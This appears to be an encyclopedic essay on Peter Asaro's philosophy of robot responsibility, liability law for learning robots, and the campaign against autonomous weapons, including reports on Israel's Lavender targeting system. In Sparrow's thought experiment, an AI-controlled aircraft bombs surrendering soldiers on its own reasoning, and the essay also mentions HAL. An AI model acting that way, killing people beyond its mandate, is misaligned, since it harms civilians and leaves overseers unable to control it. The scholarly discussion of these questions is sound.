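# Peter Asaro on robot responsibility and the campaign against autonomous weapons

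## Asaro's early work on robot ethics and the founding of ICRAC, 2006–2009

Peter Asaro is a philosopher of technology who writes about robots, law and war. He asks who should be legally responsible when a robot hurts someone, and whether a machine may ever decide to kill a person. He studied at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, where he took master's degrees in computer science and philosophy and then a doctorate in the history, philosophy and sociology of science. He has also done engineering work on artificial intelligence, robot vision and the language interface of the question-answering engine Wolfram|Alpha. He is now Professor of Media Studies at The New School in New York. In 2009 he co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and experts. ICRAC is separate from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which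 promotes and interprets the law of armed conflict. Sources differ on his title at ICRAC. *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) lists him as vice-chair, The New School's faculty page *Peter Asaro* lists him as co-chair, and ICRAC lists him as chair on a page that still gives his academic rank as associate professor.

A documentary led Asaro to his work on weapons. In the interview *Military Robots and Just War Theory* (2010), he recalled reviewing a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected thought to escape its material basis some day. Asaro thought this ignored what bodies contribute to minds. He made a documentary about emotional robots, *Love Machine* (2001), which brought him an invitation to write a paper on robot ethics. While researching the paper, he noticed that the military was the field with by far the most money and also the one where robots could most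 obviously hurt people.

### Weapons, rules and responsibility

Asaro defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select targets and start the use of potentially lethal force without direct human supervision or involvement in the decision. He does not count the Predator drone, which can take off, navigate and land by itself, because a person chooses the target and decides to fire. The system can be spread across several machines, such as a surveillance drone, a computer on another continent and a missile launcher somewhere else, as long as no person is involved between the sighting and the strike. Asaro points to missile-defence systems that already worked this way within narrow limits. In 2003, Patriot batteries running in an automatic mode mistook a British Tornado and an American F-18 for enemy missiles and shot them down.

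Two requirements of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, recur throughout the debate. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality requires that the expected civilian harm not be excessive compared with the military advantage they seek. Software might conceivably become good at distinction, since part of the task is recognition, but proportionality requires a different kind of judgment. If a school stands next to a military installation, the attacker has to weigh the risk to the children against the value of the target. Asaro doubts that any machine could do this acceptably, because it depends on moral values and strategic understanding that nobody can write down as rules. He concedes that decision theorists put numbers on such values, but they get those numbers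 by asking people.

Moral responsibility is also distinct from legal liability. A person is morally responsible for a harm when they deserve blame for it. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment for a harm. A court can make a corporation pay for injuries from a badly designed product without assuming that it has a conscience.

### The 2006 paper: robots among people

In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (2006), Asaro begins by asking whether a robot that receives conflicting orders from two people should obey the one who owns it, the one with more power, or the one with the more ethical request. "Robot ethics" could mean the ethics of the people who design and use robots, the ethical rules designers build into them, or the ethics of how people and robots should treat each other. Asaro argued that a useful theory has to cover all three, because each is part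 of the same problem of distributing responsibility among people and machines.

Asaro therefore insists that a robot is part of a "socio-technical system", which includes the machine and its designers, manufacturers, owners and users. He gives the example of a car, a dangerous machine for which the driver now carries most of the responsibility. When engineers build an automated driver, they take over that responsibility, and the car itself never acquires it.

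Asaro thought a robot could in principle acquire moral agency, which he placed on a continuum rather than drawing a sharp line between moral agents and everything else. A hospital robot that hands out medicine, for example, might have one dose left and several dying patients. If the robot's output settles who gets the dose, the choice has moral weight even if it is random, and Asaro calls this a robot with moral significance. Designers might also give it principles for weighing one patient's need against another's (moral intelligence), or the ability to learn new ethical lessons (dynamic moral intelligence). It would still not be a full moral agent, which might require consciousness, a capacity for pain, or reflection on its own values. Full agency would also bring rights as well as exposure to punishment. Children already occupy a middle position, since they make choices but cannot sign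 contracts, and the law does not hold them fully responsible.

The paper warns that people will be tempted to move robots along this continuum too early, because treating a machine as the author of an act lets them avoid owning up to what they did through it. In a variant text of *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, Asaro contrasts robots with a hurricane, which kills people and destroys homes, but which nobody blames because it is an act of nature. A robot is an artefact, so its designers and users bear responsibilities.

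Asaro recommended law over moral theory for sorting out those responsibilities. No moral theory is generally accepted, whereas courts regularly settle questions of responsibility and, in his view, do it fairly well. Engineers will probably first encounter robot ethics as a legal requirement. Courts have also long dealt with parties that are hard to classify, such as corporations, and can proceed without deciding what moral agency is. He took up the details of liability in a paper the following year. The drawback of his recommendation is that a court can decide who pays damages without deciding who deserves blame, which is much of what people want to know after a wartime killing.

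Asaro expected military robots to be the ones that forced these questions on the public. He noted that armies make responsibility explicit because commanders answer for their orders, and that militaries were deliberately keeping "humans in the loop" to decide what to fire at and when. He added that soldiers who carry out criminal orders usually escape blame. This understates their liability, since international law from the Nuremberg trials onward has not accepted an order as an automatic excuse. But he was right that technology could already remove the human from many of these military systems, and that the pressure to do so would grow.

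### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, concluded that nobody could be blamed in cases in the middle of this continuum. He came to the subject in a similar way to Asaro. Sparrow (2010) recalled that he was writing about robot pets such as Sony's Aibo when he discovered how much robotics research the military funded.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, starts from the premise that justice in war requires someone to be able to take responsibility for each death. He writes that killing people without meeting this condition treats them like vermin, and that their families are owed an answer about who killed them and why. He then imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The AI has not malfunctioned. It bombs them for a reason, perhaps because guarding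 prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face it when an AI makes the decision.

Sparrow argues that the programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have told the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the buyer accepted the risk. And a machine that learns from experience will eventually make choices that its makers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

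Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible for an autonomous weapon, just as an officer who orders an artillery barrage answers for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this comparison for the weapons of 2007. He thinks it fails for a machine that really selects its own targets, because the officer would be punished for a decision that someone or something else made.

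The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. On the accounts of punishment Sparrow finds most plausible, the offender must suffer in a way that could move us to pity or to remorse if we had convicted the wrong party. No existing or foreseeable weapon came close to this. If one ever did, it would be a person, and sending it to die in place of human soldiers would defeat the purpose of building it.

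A machine can therefore be too independent for its users to be responsible for its actions, yet too limited to be responsible for them itself. Others have called this the responsibility gap. Sparrow compares it with the use of child soldiers, who choose and act but cannot grasp the moral weight of what they do. Asaro had used children to show that society already handles partial agency, whereas Sparrow uses them to show how badly it can go. He concludes that deploying such weapons would be unethical unless someone can be held responsible for their decisions.

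Sparrow's argument is most open to attack in what it says about the officer. Someone who releases a weapon knowing that its behaviour is unpredictable has still made a choice, and it is not obvious why he or she should not answer for the results, as the artillery officer does. Sparrow's reply depends on the machine "really choosing", and he admits that the sense in which it could have done otherwise remains somewhat mysterious. For Asaro, the robot makes little difference if the people who send it accept responsibility as they would for a missile, and courts hold them to it when the target turns out to be a school. He worries that they will escape blame by saying they trusted a safety mechanism. Good law could prevent that, but it could not resolve Sparrow's problem, because on his account any law that assigned responsibility would punish the wrong person.

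Sparrow grants that keeping a human in charge of each shot would avoid the problem, but he did not expect this to last. Combat, especially in the air, is becoming too fast for human reactions, enemies can jam the link to a distant operator, and once one country drops the requirement, its rivals will have reason to follow. Asaro answers a similar argument about speed by pointing to the "Star Wars" missile-defence programme, whose supporters wanted automatic retaliation because people would react too slowly to a nuclear attack. If such an attack is very unlikely and the automatic system can go wrong in many ways, the system may be the greater danger. This argument is persuasive about nuclear war but weaker against Sparrow's example of fighter aircraft, where fast engagements are normal.

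### The 2008 paper: robots and the start of wars

In *How Just Could a Robot War Be?* (2008), Asaro assessed robot soldiers using the philosopher Michael Walzer's account of just war theory, which addresses when a state may go to war and how it may then fight. Later writers took up Asaro's argument about the decision to go to war. Leaders of a democracy lose political support when they fight a war their citizens do not want, in large part because of the expected deaths among their own soldiers. They have learned to limit this loss by choosing relatively safe forms of fighting and buying technology that keeps soldiers out of danger, and robot soldiers would limit it further. Asaro wrote that one of the strongest moral objections to robot soldiers is the worry that leaders could more easily "take an unwilling nation into war".

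Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, quote this passage and argue that it fails as an objection based on just war theory. The theory permits war only as a last resort, so if leaders have not properly tried the alternatives, they are at fault and their war is unjust whatever weapons they own. They add that no one can total the harm from a series of future wars and show that robots make it worse. These are fair points about whether the argument belongs in just war theory, but they don't dispute its central factual claim, and Blanchard and Taddeo accept that the feared wars may happen.

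The United States carried out drone strikes in Pakistan, a country with which it was not at war. Asaro argued that drones allowed a lethal presence there that would otherwise have required Pakistan's open consent, an act of war, or risk to pilots and commandos. The strikes are a good example of how making force easier to use widens a government's options. But people flew those drones by remote control, so the example counts against remote weapons as much as autonomous ones.

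Unintended war is a danger more specific to autonomous weapons. A system that can open fire by itself might do so when no political or military leader wants a fight, and an enemy's systems might respond. Asaro later compared this with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones average down by about 1,000 points. Autonomy also makes it harder to assign blame for a wrongful killing, either because no operator can be identified or because the system was so unpredictable that punishing the operator would be unfair, a point for which Asaro cites Sparrow.

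The 2008 paper did not call for a ban. According to a magazine summary on the Lifeboat Foundation's page *Dr. Peter Mario Asaro*, he concluded that just war theory makes robot soldiers neither wholly acceptable nor wholly unacceptable. In the interview, for which he received the questions in late July 2009, Asaro was far more definite, saying "we should seek an international ban on all autonomous lethal systems". He had come to see just war theory as a weak basis for a ban, since it cannot rule out a weapon that both sides agree to use. Treaties rest on mutual interest and can be somewhat arbitrary. For example, states banned blinding lasers, although blinding a soldier is milder than killing one. He thought they banned anti-personnel landmines largely because maimed children caused outrage, clearance was expensive, and giving the mines up barely changed the balance of power. He seems to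 have worried too little about that last condition, because states will not give up autonomous weapons so readily if they prove as useful in combat as Sparrow expected.

### Four founders at Sheffield

In September 2009 Asaro and Sparrow founded ICRAC with Noel Sharkey and Jürgen Altmann. Popular Science's *No Nuke-Wielding Bots in Space, Pleads New Robot Arms Control Committee* (2009) describes Sharkey as a robotics expert at the University of Sheffield and Altmann as a physicist at Dortmund, and lists Asaro at Rutgers University.

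Their declaration, ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009), is only a few sentences long, and it asks for less than one might expect. The founders called on the international community to begin urgently discussing arms control for military robots. They wanted that discussion to consider:

- the potential of these systems to lower the threshold of armed conflict;
- a prohibition on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous systems, because "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people";
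- limits on the range and weapons of remotely operated systems, and on deploying them in ways that threaten other states;
- a ban on arming unmanned systems with nuclear weapons;
- a prohibition on robot space weapons.

Asaro's argument about the threshold of war is first on the list, but Sparrow's argument about responsibility is missing. It was included a year later in a longer statement, which a majority of participants endorsed at a workshop in Berlin in October 2010. They declared that at least one human being must be personally responsible and legally accountable for any decision about the use of force and its foreseeable consequences. The statement allowed exceptions where automation had long been customary or where there was a compelling case that human life needed protection from an immediate threat. Missile defences such as Patriot could plausibly qualify.

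ICRAC's founders had asked only for a discussion, which allowed Sharkey (2014) to announce in May 2014, in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission*, that the group had achieved the first part of its aim. Two months later, its members adopted a new statement calling for a binding treaty under which states would give up all development, testing, production and use of autonomous weapon systems (Sauer 2014, *ICRAC's new mission statement*).

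## Who is liable when a robot causes harm: Asaro's legal work, 2007–2016

Most of the robots that injure people will be working in streets, homes and warehouses, and Asaro wrote about liability for these injuries in the same years as his work on weapons. He presented "Robots and Responsibility from a Legal Perspective" at a workshop in Rome on 14 April 2007. In a passage that the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo quotes, Asaro repeats his 2006 case for starting with law rather than moral theory. He then contributed to the legal discussion in *Autonomous Military Robotics* by Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008), a report for the US Office of Naval Research. His chapter "A Body to Kick, But Still No Soul to Damn" followed in the MIT Press volume *Robot Ethics*. The book is dated 2012, but Lin (2011), one of its editors, announced it the previous December in *Robot ethics book released by MIT Press*.

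The chapter's title adapts a remark by Edward Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor of England. In the version that Fortune (2015) prints, Thurlow doubted that corporations could feel guilt, since they have "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". Courts still found ways to deal with corporations. A robot does have a body, but it is unclear what punishing it physically would achieve.

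One example can illustrate all the doctrines. A shop buys a delivery robot that keeps learning from its trips after the sale. The robot later takes a route that nobody programmed or tested, knocks down a pedestrian and breaks her hip.

### The robot as a product

In Anglo-American law, a civil court makes a wrongdoer compensate the victim, and a criminal court punishes on behalf of society. Lin and colleagues begin with civil law because a court can apply it without deciding whether robots have minds. The court can treat the delivery robot as an ordinary product, like a toaster, and the pedestrian can sue the manufacturer for negligence, or failing to take reasonable care.

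She could argue that the manufacturer failed to warn. Perhaps its engineers knew that the robots sometimes learned to cut across footpaths, but they told nobody. A warning in the manual might protect the manufacturer against the shop, but it would do little for a pedestrian who never saw it. Or she could argue that the manufacturer should have foreseen the danger even if it did not. Her lawyers would call experts to testify that the risk was obvious, and the manufacturer would reply that it tested its robots as carefully as its competitors did. Lin and colleagues are unimpressed by this "industry standard" defence because it gives engineers no guidance on what they ought to do.

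A court can also divide the blame. If a poor camera and the shop's instruction to hurry both contributed to the accident, the judge might assign 10% of the blame to one company and 90% to the other. Many jurisdictions also apply joint and several liability, which lets the pedestrian collect the whole sum from either company.

Foreseeability is the hardest part of the claim to prove, because the robot learned its route after it left the factory. But courts in negligence cases generally ask whether the defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. An engineer would worry first about collisions in a heavy machine that moves among pedestrians, so the injured woman's claim is stronger than the novelty of the route suggests. It would be much weaker if she had been hurt in the rush to get out after the robot set off a fire alarm, having learned that the alarm opened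 a locked door.

### The robot as an agent

Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could treat many robots as agents, so that responsibility falls on whoever gave the robot permission to act, just as an athlete is bound by a contract that his agent signs for him. They suggest a statute to make this explicit, but warn that a careless one could deter buyers or shield manufacturers who designed their robots badly.

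The closest existing doctrine for the delivery robot is vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for harm that an employee does on the job. Asaro (2016), in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, explains its limit with an example from his earlier chapter. The employer pays if a driver hits a parked car while making deliveries, but if the driver has taken the truck to visit a friend, which lawyers call a "frolic", the driver pays. If the robot's new route counted as a frolic, the shop would not be liable, and the pedestrian would have a claim against a machine with no money. *Machines Without Principals* makes the same point with HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which at some stage in the film became an "agent" of no one.

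The delivery robot is a poor fit for this exception. Employers escape liability for a frolic because the driver is pursuing his own purposes, but the robot was still delivering the shop's parcels. It is more like a driver who takes a reckless shortcut, for which employers are ordinarily liable. Lin and colleagues argue similarly, in reply to Sparrow, that a robot that learns may find new means to its goals but cannot replace goals its makers have fixed, and that the person who chose to use it is responsible for that choice of tool.

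Vicarious liability is also hard to apply to robots because an employer is normally liable only if the employee did something wrong, and a machine owes nobody a duty of care. A judge would have to pretend that it did, perhaps by asking whether a human courier who moved in the same way would have been careless. Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, accepts such fictions and suggests that courts might even attribute mens rea, the guilty state of mind that most crimes require, to a robot if this made it easier to hold the owner liable.

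Pagallo looks further back to Roman law, under which a slave had no rights or duties but could do business that affected the master's rights and duties. Some writers have proposed the same status for software agents. Pagallo thinks they simplify Roman law and that the analogy can mislead. He keeps the idea of liability for someone else's behaviour, which he thinks should lead lawyers to revise their traditional framework more than Asaro proposed.

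### Personhood and punishment

A legislature could also make the robot itself the defendant. Corporations, which can own property and sign contracts, are the obvious precedent. Lin and colleagues discuss a thought experiment by the legal scholar Lawrence Solum, who in 1992 imagined an AI managing a trust. Solum thought a court deciding whether to let the AI stand trial would ask whether it was a moral agent and whether anyone could punish it.

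The idea reached the European Parliament in 2016, when a draft report suggested making some robots "electronic persons". Robohub's *Law-abiding robots?* (2016) noted that the report was a set of recommendations and far from becoming law. The European Commission left the idea out of its AI strategy in April 2018. Bertolini and Episcopo (2022), in *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?*, separate the question of what a robot is from the practical uses of legal status. In practice, legal status would let the delivery robot hold a bank account from which the pedestrian could collect. But someone would have to fund the account, and compulsory insurance would pay her the same amount without making the robot a person. Personhood could leave her worse off if the shop put very little into the account and then argued that the debt was the robot's.

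Asaro adds that it would be unclear who the person was. If the manufacturer had sold a thousand robots running the same program and one of them hit a pedestrian, the defendant might be that robot or all thousand copies.

Punishment is harder still because, Lin and colleagues argue, each of its traditional aims depends on a moral agent. Retribution settles an offender's debt to society, but an act without a moral agent behind it is an accident and creates no debt. Reform improves someone's character, whereas an engineer who retrains a robot is fixing a fault. Deterrence requires others to recognise that they face a similar choice and could suffer the same fate. Scrapping the robot would prevent another accident, as putting down a dangerous dog does, but it wouldn't punish anyone. Lin and colleagues concede that machine learning might serve some of the purposes of reform and deterrence, and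 they leave open whether engineers could build a robot that could really be punished.

Fines work on corporations because corporations exist to make money. The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan, writing in Fortune, generalises from this, arguing that punishment works by interfering with goals, which machines also have. A court could stop the delivery robot from delivering by taking it off the streets, but the shop would bear the loss. If the aim is to make the shop more careful, the court could fine the shop.

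### The liability problem

By 2016 Asaro thought the difficulty was more basic. In his paper of that year, he explains that a person operating a machine can stop it, and lawmakers can influence how people use it by holding operators responsible for what happens, but autonomy weakens both controls. His project on regulating autonomous agents was meant to solve this problem. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, had recommended a grant of $116,974 for the project, according to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Peter Asaro*.

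Asaro argues that two factors together defeat ordinary liability. The first is unpredictability. A manufacturer can test a learned program before the sale, but if the program keeps learning on the street, its behaviour depends on data that nobody can foresee. The second is that the robot has causal agency without legal agency, meaning that it acts in the world but cannot answer for its actions in court. The law can hold a person responsible for using a hammer as a weapon, but when a delivery robot learns a bad route from its surroundings, the influence that changed it was data, which cannot be held liable. Like Sparrow, Asaro compares the manufacturer to the parents of a grown child, although a victim can sue a grown child and cannot sue a robot.

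Neither factor alone would be an insurmountable problem. Asaro accepts that unpredictability is manageable if the people who introduce it are liable for the results, but he seems not to notice how much this concedes. The delivery robot's manufacturer could have switched off learning at the factory but chose not to, presumably because a robot that learns sells better. A court can judge that choice even if nobody could have predicted the robot's route. Asaro was also too confident that engineers could analyse a system like any other machine if it stopped learning before sale. Large neural networks surprise their makers even after training has ended, so the problem is wider than he described.

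He considers three remedies that courts and legislatures already use. Joint and several liability compensates the pedestrian if one of the defendants is rich. But companies that expect to pay the damages will stop customers from modifying their robots, which would hurt hobbyists and open-source developers. Those developers could rarely afford to compensate her if their own code caused the accident.

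Strict liability applies whether or not the liable party was at fault. The keeper of a tiger pays for whatever the tiger does if it escapes, while the rule for keepers of domestic animals is milder. Some roboticists have proposed sorting robots in the same way, and Asaro asks how anyone would know that a learning robot was tame and would stay tame. He also expects strict liability to slow the adoption of useful machines, because the owner or manufacturer would take on a large risk of unknown size. Kingston (2018) gives this some support in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, reporting an estimate that American settlements over faulty product design are typically almost ten times as large as those over human negligence.

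The fear of slower adoption is a weak reason to leave the pedestrian without compensation. If the manufacturer doesn't pay for her broken hip, she does, and the robot then looks cheaper than it is. A manufacturer can also spread the cost over every robot it sells. Asaro has a better case against making the shop strictly liable, since a small business may not know how far the robot can change itself or be able to control it.

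Insurance could spread the risk, but Asaro points out that insurers must first be able to estimate it. This is less of a barrier than it sounds, because insurers price car insurance from the record of thousands of drivers without being able to predict what any one of them will do. The catastrophic risks he mentions are more troubling, because a bad update could send a thousand delivery robots down the wrong path on the same morning, whereas drivers make their mistakes separately.

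Asaro is left with four broad policies:

- prohibit autonomous agents as too risky, and lose their benefits;
- permit them and let some victims go without compensation, which he expects would turn the public against the technology;
- impose a heavy rule such as strict liability, which might work for self-driving cars and medical robots but would confine the field to rich companies;
- rethink agency, causation and responsibility from the beginning.

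He prefers the last but admits that "it is not yet clear how this might work". *Regulation and the Liability Problem for Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Asaro, 2017) lists possible tools, including ethics boards and technical safety mechanisms, under "future work".

In his 2006 paper, Asaro recommended law because courts can settle cases without deciding what agency is. But ten years later, he rejected practical schemes for building accountability into large systems as ad hoc, because they did not define autonomous agency or set out how to regulate it. An injured pedestrian needs a rule that determines who pays, and can do without a definition of autonomous agency.

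### Can existing law cope?

Asaro had made a similar point to Communications of the ACM, saying that product liability has a settled structure and that "for the most part, it applies to these systems as it always has". He expected some hard cases, which would lead courts to develop new precedents.

In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, Casey (2020) defends negligence as a solution "hiding in plain sight". The title plays on *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself", a doctrine that lets a court infer carelessness from the kind of accident that does not normally happen without it. The pedestrian would not have to find the faulty step in the robot's learning. The fact that a robot ran into someone on a footpath in daylight may be enough evidence, and the manufacturer would then have to explain what happened. This makes negligence easier to prove, but a manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution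 would still win.

Rachum Twaig (2020) agrees with Asaro that negligence, strict liability and compulsory insurance are all inadequate but, unlike Asaro, proposes giving manufacturers specific duties, such as monitoring their robots, building in emergency brakes and issuing software patches. A manufacturer that neglected these duties would be liable, while one that met them would be judged under the ordinary rules. In the example, the court would ask whether anyone was monitoring what the robots had learned and whether they could have been stopped remotely. Engineers can answer these questions, and manufacturers would benefit from keeping control of their robots after the sale.

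According to Balkin, one reason to settle such rules early is that companies will take credit for a robot's unexpected behaviour when it is profitable, but claim that nobody could have foreseen it when someone is hurt.

### Robots as criminals

If the shop had ignored several near misses, prosecutors might charge its managers with criminal negligence. Asaro thinks no human could be convicted unless someone intended the harm or should have foreseen a serious risk of it.

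Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli scholar of criminal law, argued in 2010 that the robot might sometimes be guilty. He described three routes to a conviction. A person who uses a robot as an innocent instrument commits the crime himself. A programmer or user may be liable for an offence that was a natural and probable consequence of his actions. And the machine may be directly liable if it carried out the act and met the mental requirement. Hallevy interprets that requirement in terms of what a system does, so taking in and processing facts can count as knowledge. Deleting the software would correspond to execution, and a period out of service to prison. Hallevy shows that a machine might fit the definition of a crime, but his penalties are open to the objection about punishment, because a month out of service would mean nothing to the delivery robot.

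Ying Hu's "Robot Criminals" (2019) is harder to dismiss because Hu argues that convicting a robot would tell society the act was wrong and relieve some of the victim's distress. She would convict only a robot that can make moral decisions, act on them and communicate its reasons, and the humans involved would stay liable for their own part. The delivery robot does not qualify because it was choosing a route and had no moral reasons to give. Mulligan's *Revenge Against Robots* also takes seriously the satisfaction victims might get from seeing a robot punished.

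*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) reports surveys in which people wanted to punish automated agents even though they attributed no mental states to them. They also did not expect the punishment to achieve retribution or deterrence. The desire Hu and Mulligan describe is therefore real, but these results give little reason to think convicting a robot would satisfy it.

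### The law in December 2026

The European Union is extending product liability through its revised Product Liability Directive of 23 October 2024, which replaces a 1985 law. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. The pedestrian must show that the robot was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive counts software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. Its preamble states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one if the pedestrian shows that it is likely.

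This resolves much of the problem of unpredictability without anyone having to decide whether the robot is an agent. The directive also addresses some of Asaro's worry about hobbyists by exempting free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But a manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence.

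She cannot use the directive against the shop if the shop merely used the robot. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have made such claims easier by giving victims access to evidence and letting courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so national law still governs her claim against the shop.

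## The 2012 argument that a human must make each decision to kill

A court can order a company to pay for a broken hip, but money is a poor remedy for a wrongful killing in war, so Asaro wanted a rule for weapons that applies before anyone fires. He had already come to see just war theory as too weak a basis for a ban. In his 2012 paper for the *International Review of the Red Cross*, he looked for a stronger one in international humanitarian law and in human rights law, which protects the rights to life and due process in peacetime as well as in war.

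Reduced to its steps, his argument is:

1. IHL and the right to due process require human judgement before each use of lethal force.
2. Someone who holds the authority to kill may pass it only to another agent who can bear responsibility for using it.
3. A machine cannot bear that responsibility.
4. Therefore nobody may give a machine the authority to kill, however accurate it is.

### Judgement and command

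Asaro supports the first premise with the rules on civilians who join the fighting. Such civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and ICRC guidelines set three conditions for judging when they do. The act must be likely to damage one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects (the threshold of harm). It must cause that harm in one step, or form an integral part of an operation that does (direct causation). Its purpose must be to support one side at the other's expense (belligerent nexus).

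Suppose soldiers break into a shop to rob and beat the owner, and he shoots at them. His shots meet the first two conditions but not the third, because he is defending himself against violence that IHL prohibits. He therefore remains a protected civilian, though he might look just like an insurgent on a drone's video feed.

Asaro thinks computers mastered chess because its rules need no interpretation, whereas the rules of international humanitarian law do. Proportionality is harder still for a computer to judge, because commanders partly settle the values at stake as they weigh them. Asaro concludes that the law imposes a duty to deliberate, which an army could not fulfil by reaching the right answer some other way.

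Asaro finds the same duty in the courts. He describes due process as the right to question a rule and whether it fits one's own case, and to appeal to human understanding. A program that decided cases would take this right away even if its verdicts were good. The comparison is weak for war, because an enemy soldier gets no hearing and an attacker may lawfully kill him in his sleep. But Asaro asks only for a considered decision about each use of force, not about each person who dies. An officer who shells a barracks can meet that standard without thinking about every soldier inside.

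Asaro bases the second premise on command responsibility. Authority to use force passes down from the commander-in-chief to the private, and at every level a human holds both the authority and the responsibility. An officer may delegate a task to a subordinate but must supervise the subordinate's work. A machine cannot take on a subordinate's obligations, so the officer cannot delegate them to it.

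A critic could reply that an officer who launches an autonomous weapon delegates nothing, because she is using a tool and answers for the result. Asaro holds drivers responsible for what their cruise control does. He thinks autonomous weapons are different because they remove human judgement from the decision to start the attack. His answer makes the second premise depend on the first, because if the officer's judgement at launch were enough, she would have delegated nothing improper.

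The US Air Force divides an attack into six steps, which it calls the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Software may help to find something, fix its position, follow it and assess the damage. Asaro calls a system autonomous if it carries out the "target" or "engage" step without direct human control. He admits that landmines and some missile defences already come close, and would let treaty negotiators decide which borderline cases to exempt.

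### Meaningful human control

Armies often describe a system as safe because it keeps a "human in the loop". Asaro argues that having a human in the loop is necessary but not sufficient. He imagines a poorly trained operator who must press a button to approve each target listed on a screen, and who might be "no better than an automaton". The operator also needs time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable for the decision. Asaro adds that engineers who design a system that denies people these things are acting irresponsibly.

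In the same paper, Asaro wrote that a human must be "meaningfully involved" in each decision to use lethal force. Diplomats adopted the phrase "meaningful human control", which is usually credited to Article 36, a British disarmament group that began using it in 2013. Asaro had cited the group's March 2012 call for a ban. He and the group belonged to the same small circle of campaigners, and it is hard to say who influenced whom.

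ICRAC's May 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General gives a longer list of conditions. The people who operate a weapon or decide to deploy it must know what is happening in the target area at the time of the attack, notice when the situation changes, and be able to suspend the attack quickly. ICRAC also cites automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. Because of this bias, even a well-trained operator with enough time might not always use that time well.

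### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 described something very close to the screen Asaro had imagined. Its sources said the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to score almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they resembled known militants. Fortune (2024) reported that the resulting list of potential targets reached 37,000 people at one point, and that the army knew the system was only about 90% accurate. Longreads' *Lavender the AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (2024) quotes one source who said they normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. The same source said the human often acted only as a "rubber stamp". These sources are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their account. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands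 in Gaza* reports the Israeli military's reply that analysts must examine each target independently.

If the account is accurate, an officer working at that speed could approve 180 targets an hour. At 90% accuracy, about 18 of them would not be militants, and checking that each target was male would catch only the errors where the target was a woman. Officers did not have to look at the raw intelligence or at why the machine had chosen someone, so they lacked information as well as time, and better training would have done little to help. An officer remained accountable on paper, but Asaro points out that people are less inclined to blame someone who had to decide in a rush. The outcome therefore resembles Sparrow's responsibility gap, even though a human approved every strike.

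+972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* says that these are not fully autonomous weapons, but Asaro's definition leaves some doubt. If the officer's approval counts as control of the "target" step, Lavender falls outside the definition. But he also calls a system autonomous when it can attack without "deliberate and specific" human consideration, and a 20-second check of the target's sex hardly counts as that kind of consideration.

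In another submission to the Secretary-General, in April 2025, ICRAC objected first to the data such systems use. To train the software, someone has to label people with vague categories such as "affiliates" of an armed group, so the software can be no better at distinction than those labels (ICRAC 2025). Armies also begin to pick targets by statistical suspicion instead of observable signs of a threat. ICRAC's strongest claim is that producing targets faster makes human judgement impossible or meaningless. This goes a little too far, since an army could generate a thousand names and review ten a day. But armies buy these systems for their speed. Stanley (2026), testifying to Congress for the Pentagon's AI office, said its tools had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". That timeline covers the whole process, so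 the human check must take even less time.

Some American proposals would require a minimum check. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show*, suggests at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation and the attack, a quarter of the time the Lavender source spent rubber-stamping each target. A bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) is closer to Asaro's conditions because it addresses the operator's information as well as their presence. For the first five years, it would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI.

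### Could robots obey the law better than soldiers?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known case for autonomous weapons. *Robots and Respect* (Sparrow 2016) summarises his argument that a robot can take greater risks to confirm its target, because no soldier dies if the enemy destroys it, and that it will have better sensors, combine information faster and never shoot out of fear or anger. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would turn international humanitarian law and the rules of engagement into constraints and block any attack that broke them. He compares the robot with soldiers as they actually behave, a lower standard than the law sets.

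Asaro replies that remote control already takes soldiers out of danger, which removes much of their fear, without automating the decision to fire. He adds that if software could tell civilians from combatants better than people can, an army could use it to advise a soldier, who would still make the decision.

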